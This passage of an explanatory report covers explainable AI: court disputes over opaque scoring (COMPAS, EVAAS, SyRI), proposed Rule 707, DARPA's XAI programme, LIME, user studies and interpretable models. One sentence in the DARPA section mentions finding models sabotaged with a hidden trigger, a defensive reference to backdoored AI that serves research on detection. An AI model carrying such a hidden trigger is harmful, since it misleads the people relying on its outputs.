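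The two sides settled that October, so no court made a final ruling on whether the district had violated the Constitution. The union's press release, which Ravitch (2017) reposted, said the district had agreed not to use the scores to fire a teacher as long as the teacher couldn't "independently test or challenge" them.

The district could have said, as the Wisconsin justices did, that both sides had the same information, but this didn't save it from the lawsuit. However, Loomis's judge gave several reasons for the sentence besides the score, while a teacher's score could be a large part of the case for firing her.

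Testing a score is different from hearing the reason for it. Suppose the district tells a teacher that her score is low because her pupils improved less than expected in mathematics. That may accurately describe what EVAAS calculated even if someone has entered another teacher's pupils under her name, and she couldn't find the mistake from the explanation alone. If she has the data and the formula, a statistician can recalculate her score and find it, even if the formula is too complicated to explain to her.

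Recalculating the score would show only whether SAS had done the sums correctly, not whether test results are a good measure of teaching. Recalculating Loomis's scores likewise wouldn't show whether people with high scores commit more crimes. To find that out, researchers have to follow people after their release and compare what they do with what the scores predicted. The Wisconsin court had some such evidence from other states, but nobody outside Northpointe could recalculate the scores.

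A reason for a risk score is more useful than a recalculation when the dispute is about which factors should count. If a defendant learns that his score rose because of where he lives, he can argue that the law shouldn't punish him for his address. Even a perfect recalculation wouldn't give him grounds for that argument.

The Dutch government used a secret system called SyRI, which combined data about citizens to look for fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. When the system was challenged in court, the state would not let the judges verify the risk model, so they could not independently check the government's claims about it. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. Bouter (2020), who considers the victory a sham, quotes the court's finding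 that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case, says that the government did not appeal, so the ruling is final.

The Dutch judges asked whether the law struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on private life. They held it against the state that there was no way to check SyRI, and they did not have to prove that the system made mistakes. Loomis, by contrast, had to show that his sentencing was unfair without seeing the formula.

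Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection than in teacher evaluation, because people who know what triggers an investigation may be able to avoid one. This is a reason not to publish the model, but a government could still let a court or an independent inspector test it in private.

None of these disputes depended on a machine-learned model too complex to understand. COMPAS may have been fairly simple, and research that Justice Abrahamson cited found that a model using just four facts predicted arrests equally well. Disclosure would have solved much of the problem in Wisconsin and Houston without explainable AI methods.

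### What judges may let a jury hear

Loomis had also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, which American judges use to decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough to present at trial. The Wisconsin justices didn't consider this argument because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. At trial, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert who relies on an AI system to show that the system is reliable.

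The rule is less clear about AI evidence that comes without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system but has no idea how it works. In an abstract posted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

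In 2025 the committee that drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, chaired by the federal judge Jesse Furman, proposed a new Rule 707. If a machine's output would count as expert testimony had it come from a person, the side presenting it would have to meet the same standards of reliability that apply to expert testimony. The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

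In their comments, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem to solve yet, and most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

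The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 so that it covers only AI. Under the new version, the side using AI evidence must give the other side reasonable notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof of reliability.

A note to the draft says that when nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually find that the evidence has not met the standard. The side presenting the evidence can overcome this if an expert shows how the developers trained the system and if evidence such as validation studies shows that it rarely makes mistakes. The committee would therefore accept good evidence of accuracy in place of an explanation of the individual result.

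This seems reasonable if the tests resemble the case. A facial recognition system might make one mistake in ten thousand comparisons of clear passport photos, but many more with blurred images from a street camera. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system under similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators and the other side can access it. These questions would have been hard to answer for COMPAS in 2016, since its formula was secret and Wisconsin had not validated it.

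A defendant can't tell from an error rate, even a very low one, whether his case is one of the errors, and he can't cross-examine the system. The committee suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable. This resembles the Wisconsin cautions, except that the jury would hear the warning only after the evidence had passed a reliability test.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided not to release the new draft for comment. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was necessary. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges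 Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

American states haven't agreed on a solution either. Bellin looks for one in hearsay law, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. Furman's committee thought hearsay rules were unlikely to apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine whoever made the statement. In Canada, Ontario is also drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes for civil cases. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was due in November.

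### When the judge uses the AI

Rule 707 would cover the evidence that parties bring to court, but judges may also use AI to help them reach a decision. In November 2026, University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin publicised a study of how explanations affect people who lose such cases. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another got an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got none.

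Both kinds of explanation increased trust and made people less likely to say they would appeal. The researchers used seven-point scales:

| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

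The researchers found that explanations built trust mainly by making people feel that the process was fair. Feeling treated with respect was the strongest factor, accounting for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust.

The participants had nothing at stake, and someone who has actually lost custody of a child might be harder to reassure. Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal remained slightly above the middle of the scale. But the effects on trust are large enough to matter if they carry over to real courts.

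The study measured how people responded to explanations, not whether the explanations were faithful. People who had to imagine the ruling also could not check what they read about the AI. A court might therefore gain as much trust from a plausible but false explanation. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues warned of this when they argued that machine explanations are too good at giving decisions authority.

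A fall in appeals could be good or bad, depending on who stops appealing. Suppose that 1,000 people lose their cases, and that 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, half of the people appeal. A convincing but unfaithful explanation might reassure everyone equally, while a faithful one might help people recognise whether the ruling against them was a mistake. With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

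| | Appeals against the 900 sound rulings | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Convincing but unfaithful explanation | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Faithful explanation that helps people spot errors | 320 | 80 | 400 |

Either explanation reduces appeals by a fifth, so a court could not tell which worked better by counting appeals alone. The unfaithful explanation causes ten more people to leave wrong rulings unchallenged, while the faithful one leads thirty more people with wrong rulings to appeal.

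Loomis could have been one of those ten. Suppose COMPAS had scored him high mainly because of his age at first arrest, but a post-hoc explanation had attributed the score to his twelve arrests. He would have checked the number of arrests, found it correct, and perhaps concluded that he had no grounds to complain. To find out how often this would happen, researchers could repeat the Dublin experiment with mistakes planted in some of the rulings, give some participants faithful explanations and others false ones, and count how many in each group decide to appeal.

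## DARPA's research programme on explainable AI

The US military's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), began looking for a technical solution to opaque models in 2016, the year of the *Loomis* ruling. It issued its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August. Even harsh critics of the field, such as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), credit the resulting programme with making explainable AI a formal area of research and bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream.

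### What DARPA asked for

DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst whose software searches huge amounts of data and recommends items to investigate. Such software often raises false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which items to pursue and which to cite as evidence in her report, and she is responsible for any false alarm she cites. The other was a test operator who tries out a drone or another autonomous system and decides how to use it on future missions, sometimes in conditions its designers never planned for.

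David Gunning, who created the programme, argued in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself* that an answer alone may be enough for many commercial purposes, but some government, military and medical users need to know exactly how the AI reached it.

The programme had three parts. Developers would build explainable models and the interfaces to present their explanations, for example as pictures or as a dialogue that lets the user ask for more detail. A separate team would study the psychology of explanation and advise the others. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for applicants, Gunning (2016) said he expected to fund eight to twelve development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each.

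DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. It thought deep learning was usually the most accurate technique and the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. Gunning showed applicants a chart that ranked about a dozen techniques on both scales, but he labelled it "notional", so the chart illustrated the assumption and did not test it. Advocates of interpretable models reject the assumption.

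DARPA suggested three ways to improve the trade-off. Teams could modify deep learning to produce explanations, make interpretable models more accurate, or treat any model as a black box and infer a simpler one from its behaviour. They would test their systems on two kinds of problem, one for each type of user. In data analysis, a system might identify two trucks being loaded in a video and explain to an analyst why it had flagged them. In autonomy, it would control a simulated vehicle and explain its choices to an operator.

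### How LIME explains a decision

DARPA's example of the black-box approach was LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had introduced that February. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. To explain why a model flagged a message, LIME goes through five steps:

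1. It makes many altered copies of the message by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a simple model to the scores, usually a linear one that uses only a few words. Errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.
5. It reports the simple model's coefficients as the importance of each word.

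In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model that minimises the sum of two quantities:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

- x is the original message, f is the opaque model, and ξ(x) is the explanation.
- g is a candidate from G, the family of simple models that LIME may choose from.
- z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of which words it still contains.
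- L is the total error of g, with each squared error multiplied by the weight of that copy.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any explanation with more than a fixed number of words, which rules such explanations out.
- D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

Suppose a model gives a message a relevance score of 0.90 because it contains the words "container" and "midnight". Only these two words matter, so we can list every version of the message instead of sampling. Let D be the number of deleted words. We choose σ (about 1.2) so that deleting one word halves the weight, and deleting both then reduces it to a sixteenth.

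| Words left in the message | Opaque model's score | Weight | Score from LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| "Container" only | 0.36 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| "Midnight" only | 0.24 | 1/2 | 0.28 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 1/16 | −0.20 |

The linear model with the smallest weighted error starts at −0.20, adds 0.60 for "container" and adds 0.48 for "midnight". It is accurate to within 0.04 for the original message and for copies that lack one word. For the copy that lacks both, it gives a negative score, which the real model could never produce. This error has little effect on the fit because LIME gives that copy so little weight.

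LIME's explanations are "local" in that they are supposed to hold near the original case, and whoever chooses D and σ decides what counts as near. Weighting all four versions equally would change the coefficients from 0.60 and 0.48 to 0.45 and 0.33, even though the opaque model stayed the same. In this two-word example, the equal-weight coefficients are also the SHAP values when the comparison is a message with neither word. An analyst who sees only the coefficients can't tell which setting produced them.

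Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the model behaves irregularly even for inputs close to the case being explained. They suggested estimating how well the explanation fits and showing the estimate to the user. They also tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which inputs mattered, and it found more than 90 percent of the important ones. This result is encouraging but is weaker evidence about models too complex to check this way.

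The best-known experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used a deliberately bad model. It was trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. When 27 graduate students were shown ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, ten students said they trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three still trusted the model, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25.

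The explanations revealed a real fault, which is a good argument for LIME as a tool for developers. But the students had all taken a machine learning course and saw the same pictures twice, so some might have noticed the snow the second time even without the explanations. The experiment also couldn't show whether explanations make people trust a good model too much when it occasionally makes a mistake.

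### What the programme found

Work began in May 2017 with eleven development teams and a psychology team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the evaluations were to compare four conditions: the new system with full explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and a conventional system that could not explain its decisions. This design was sensible because comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates their effect, and comparing it with the conventional system shows whether the developers had sacrificed accuracy to make it explainable.

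The programme ended in 2021, and its managers and evaluator reviewed it that year in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). About 12,700 people had taken part in user studies, roughly 1,900 of them supervised by a researcher and the rest on their own, often through online platforms. The evaluators had planned to test every team on common problems but decided that letting the teams explore a variety of problems was more valuable, so they scored the design of each team's user study instead. This probably improved the studies but made it harder to tell which kind of explanation worked best.

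Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, listed the main lessons from the user studies in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and could worsen it if the explanations took too much effort to interpret. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. Letting users give the system advice, such as a written rule for a self-driving car, increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

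Some of the techniques also made models more accurate, contrary to DARPA's original assumption. A team at the University of California, Berkeley checked whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of visual evidence as in training, and corrected its answer if not. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. People using another tool were better than automated detectors alone at finding models sabotaged with a hidden trigger.

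The psychology team's most ambitious task was to build a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. Gunning and colleagues admitted that this was "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. The programme also delivered a public toolkit of code, papers and reports. Its managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations.

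### Whether explanations improve decisions

If software is more accurate than the analyst using it, she will do better by accepting more of its recommendations, even if she learns nothing from its explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier studies that seemed to show the value of explanations. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51 percent accuracy alone and 75 percent with an AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87 percent, so the decisions would have been most accurate without the people.

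Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME. Participants earned a bonus for beating the AI's accuracy, so they had a reason not to copy it.

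| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of the answer | 88% |

People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but the explanations didn't improve their joint score. The results for books and logic questions were similar. In the beer and logic tasks, explanations of the AI's answer helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If an explanation persuades someone to accept one more of the 42 right answers and one more of the eight wrong ones, their score doesn't change.

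More faithful explanations might not have helped. Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that a person had written or selected, and these made no significant difference to accuracy either.

These results seem to contradict Turek, who reported that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The results for book reviews suggest how both could be true. Explanations improved people's accuracy on the AI's mistakes in that task by 5 percent, and most of those mistakes were easy for people to spot on their own. An explanation may help people reject a bad answer if they already know enough to see what is wrong with it, but otherwise it may just make the answer more persuasive.

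The best recent summary of the evidence is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles. In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but that gain includes the benefit of accurate advice as well as any benefit from the explanations. In a second set of comparisons, with 7,706 participants, people did only slightly better with explained advice than with the same kind of advice without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

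Explanations can be useful in some cases even if their average effect is small. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) randomly assigned 4,302 people without medical training to classify extracts from radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. The explanations improved performance, especially among people who were unsure of themselves. They also made people more likely to abandon a wrong first impression, even when the AI had made the same mistake, apparently because a poor explanation can reveal that the prediction is wrong.

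Explanations might also help people decide when to use an AI. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. Because this explanation was global and came before the work began, it was less likely to persuade them to accept any particular answer.

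Another option is to change when people see the advice. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to form their own judgement first. Liu similarly found that Chinese judges were less biased when they wrote their reasons before deciding.

Measuring trust can't settle whether explanations improve decisions, because more trust helps an analyst only if the software is reliable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust.

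### The explanations people want

Psychologists and philosophers had studied explanations long before computer scientists began producing them. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed this research and argued that most people working on AI were unaware of it. He found that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why an event happened usually want to know why it happened instead of another event they expected, which philosophers call the foil.

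Suppose an analyst asks why the software flagged a message. She may mean "Why this message and not the one he sent yesterday?" If both messages mention a container but only today's mentions midnight, the answer is "midnight", even though LIME gives "container" a larger coefficient. She might instead mean "Why did it flag the message when I thought it was harmless?", which could need a different answer. LIME doesn't distinguish between these questions. *Explainable AI* (2017), a companion paper, notes that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a general one, because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases.

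Miller also found that people expect a few selected causes rather than a complete list, and that statistics alone rarely satisfy them. Telling the analyst that 80 percent of messages like this one turn out to matter doesn't explain why they do. Explanation is also social, since a good explainer considers what the listener already believes.

These findings describe the explanations people find satisfying, which aren't always the ones that help them. A short list of causes is easier to use, but whoever chooses the causes can leave out the one that would have made the analyst suspicious.

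Bansal and colleagues tested something close to a contrastive explanation by highlighting, for some participants, the evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first. In a pilot study, this reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, but in the main experiment it did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and fewer people found it useful. Using the person's own likely answer as the foil is closer to Miller's idea. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes a method that does this, addressing the gap in that person's reasoning instead of comparing the AI's top two answers.

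### Calls to change course

Researchers have rarely checked whether their explanations work for people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found that 128 included a human study. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she works, that the team had expected 30 or 40 percent. But the search was very broad, and many of the papers may never have been meant for ordinary users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found user studies in 11 percent and new methods in 77 percent.

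Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used these methods. About three-quarters said that explanations had helped moderately or significantly, but 44 percent didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to use than because rigorous research supported it. Only 9 percent gave compliance with regulations as a goal, so the demand from courts and regulators may have had little influence on how respondents used the methods. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer.

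They want researchers to define what an explanation is for, and how to test it, before inventing more methods. Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that researchers can't agree on what makes an explanation correct because they lack a causal model of the system they are explaining, and that they should concentrate on discovering one.

Afroogh and colleagues would largely give up on post-hoc explanations for end users. They argue that any explanation of a complex model simple enough for users to understand must leave out or distort what the model does. They would instead have experts test and certify AI systems, much as doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials show that it works, even though its mechanism is not fully understood. They also point out that DARPA wanted to help end users, but that the methods have mostly helped developers find faults.

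The dilemma is less serious for narrow questions. The analyst can't understand the whole model, but she can understand that the message's score would have been 0.36 without the word "midnight", and anyone with access to the model can confirm it. Certification also leaves her unable to tell whether this message is one of the mistakes, just as a defendant who knows only a system's error rate can't tell whether the system was wrong in his case.

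Moshkovitz and colleagues consider several objections to their proposal, including that explainable AI might succeed through trial and error, as deep learning did, with the theory still catching up. They reply that deep learning researchers could tell whether a new method worked because its predictions became more accurate, while explainable AI has no comparable measure of progress. Bansal and colleagues' experiment suggests that explanations meant to support decisions could be measured by whether people who see them decide better than people who see only the AI's answer and its confidence.

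## Using a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one

Some researchers reject DARPA's assumption that accuracy trades off against explainability. They argue that an institution can often use an interpretable model without losing accuracy, so nobody has to construct an explanation afterwards. One example is a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

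In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was because another of the project's models, which learned readable rules, had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others.

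The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of the rule would have withheld the care that kept them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They could correct this in several ways, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the networks might recommend sending them home too. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It had learned the same pattern, but they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

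This choice made predictions less accurate. On one set of patients, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing would score 0.5.

### Reading and correcting an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of interpretable model. An additive model gives each fact about a patient a number of points and adds them up:

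total = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

- β₀ is the starting value. A value of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10 percent, close to the death rate in the data.
- fⱼ(xⱼ) is the number of points for one fact, such as age. The model learns a curve for each fact, while logistic regression has to use a straight line.
- fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is an adjustment for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model uses ten of these pairs.

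A doctor can view each curve as a graph. The graph for age is flat at about −0.25 until 50, then climbs to about +0.35 by 86. The graph for asthma shows it lowering the predicted risk when it should raise it. The doctor can delete that graph, which sets its points to zero, or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk.

Suppose the model has learned to give asthma −0.50 points, and a 40-year-old woman with asthma is average in every other respect:

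| | As learned | Asthma deleted | Asthma redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Asthma | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Total | −2.95 | −2.45 | −1.95 |
| Risk of death | 5% | 8% | 12% |

If the hospital treats people at home when their predicted risk is below 6 percent, it would send the patient home under the original model and admit her under either corrected version. The doctors have to choose the new value from their own knowledge, because the records contain little evidence of how asthmatics fare without intensive care. But anyone who disagrees with the value they chose can see it in the model.

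Caruana and colleagues also found problems nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk too, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive treatment. The heart rate graph had an odd shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

A post-hoc method might also have caught the asthma pattern, since SHAP would probably have given asthma a negative value for many patients. But the additive model's graphs are the whole model, so a doctor who has checked them all has seen everything the model does, and can fix a fault by changing one graph. The graphs still describe correlations, not causes, so if a hospital deleted asthma from its records and retrained the model, it could learn some of the same pattern from a related fact such as wheezing.

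The additive model was also accurate. Caruana and colleagues compared it with two opaque methods, random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. They repeated the test on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| AUC | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
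| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

### A rule list for predicting arrests

Rule lists are even easier to read than additive models, because they require no arithmetic. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced a method called CORELS that learns them from data. They applied it to defendants in Broward County, Florida, and it produced this list for predicting who would reoffend within two years:

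1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

For a 22-year-old man with two prior offences, the first rule doesn't apply because of his age, but the second does, so the prediction is yes. If one of those offences was somebody else's, correcting the record means only the last rule applies, and the prediction becomes no. Loomis couldn't check his COMPAS scores this way.

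The list is also easy to attack, because a judge can see what it does. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will reoffend and that a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences will not, which the judge may find indefensible.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(wrong predictions ÷ number of defendants) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of adding a rule. Angelino and colleagues set it to 0.005, so with 1,000 defendants a further rule has to prevent at least five mistakes. Checking every possible list would take far too long. CORELS therefore abandons an unfinished list as soon as it can prove that no way of completing it would beat the best list found so far. When no candidates are left, it has proved that its list is the best one that anyone could build from the available conditions, at least for the data used in training.

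CORELS's rule lists were right for 66.5 percent of defendants left out of its training data, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS. Opaque methods such as random forests did no better. Like COMPAS, the lists wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones, although they did not use race. Angelino and colleagues note that black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes on average, 4.4 against 2.6. Readable rules make the source of the disparity easier to see, but they don't remove it.

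### COMPAS against two facts and a crowd

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in 2018 without any special algorithm, by paying people online to read short descriptions of 1,000 Broward County defendants and predict who would reoffend. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the participants' pooled answers were right 67 percent of the time and COMPAS was right 65.2 percent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. Individual participants averaged about 62 percent.

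Dressel and Farid also trained simple models. As Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports, a logistic regression using seven facts about each defendant was 66.6 percent accurate, against 65.4 percent for COMPAS. One that used only age and the number of previous convictions performed almost identically to COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid wrote that COMPAS uses 137 pieces of information. The company that owns it, equivant (formerly Northpointe), replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. If so, the contrast between 137 facts and two is misleading, but COMPAS is still no more accurate than the two-fact model.

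A more serious objection is that the participants had an unusually easy task. They saw only a few facts, all of them useful, and learned after each prediction whether it was right. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result. But algorithms did better than people on three other sets of predictions. One set concerned violent crime, which 11 percent of the defendants went on to commit. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, while people were right 83 percent of the time with feedback and 60 percent without it. Predicting that no defendant would commit a violent crime would have been about as accurate as COMPAS.

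Lin and colleagues also found that ten more facts, on subjects such as employment and drug use, helped their statistical model rank people by risk. This suggests that two facts won't always be enough. But their model was a logistic regression, which is a readable kind of model, so the finding is not evidence that courts need an opaque one.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop CORELS, makes the best-known case against explaining opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that "explanations must be wrong". If a simpler model offered as an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, the institution could discard the opaque model and use the simpler one. If the opaque model is too complex for that, the explanation must disagree with it somewhere. An explanation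 that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person usually can't tell.

Even an explanation that always matches the model's predictions may misdescribe how the model works. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. She thinks COMPAS may not use race, only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call such simple models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

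Rudin's argument is strongest against using a simple model to represent the whole of a complex one. A counterfactual explanation, such as telling a loan applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, can be exactly true, so Rudin objects to it on practical grounds. Many different changes might have led to approval, and the bank doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant.

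### Many models with the same accuracy

Rudin's argument would matter less if interpretable models were usually much worse. She thinks they often aren't, and offers a technical reason. Let *L(f)* be the error rate of a model *f*, and *f\** the most accurate model available. The Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, contains every model that is nearly as good:

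R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }

A limited amount of data can't distinguish between all the models that fit it about equally well. For example, if the best model is 67 percent accurate, the set of models within one percentage point of it contains both COMPAS and the CORELS rule lists. Rudin reasons that when this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

This is a conjecture, as she acknowledges, but there is evidence that very different models can be equally accurate. Dressel and Farid's participants and COMPAS had nearly the same accuracy but agreed on only 692 of the 1,000 defendants. The published percentages imply that the participants correctly predicted the outcome for 163 of the other 308 and COMPAS for 145. The prediction for a defendant could therefore depend on which of two equally good methods the court used, which may be a reason to challenge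 that prediction.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the interpretable and opaque models were equally accurate.

### The current gap in accuracy

Opaque models for tabular data (rows and columns, such as loan files and patient records) have improved since Caruana and Rudin made their comparisons. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still describes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used version of Caruana's additive model, as competitive with leading opaque models, but this is based on only a few standard datasets and on figures from the EBM software's own documentation.

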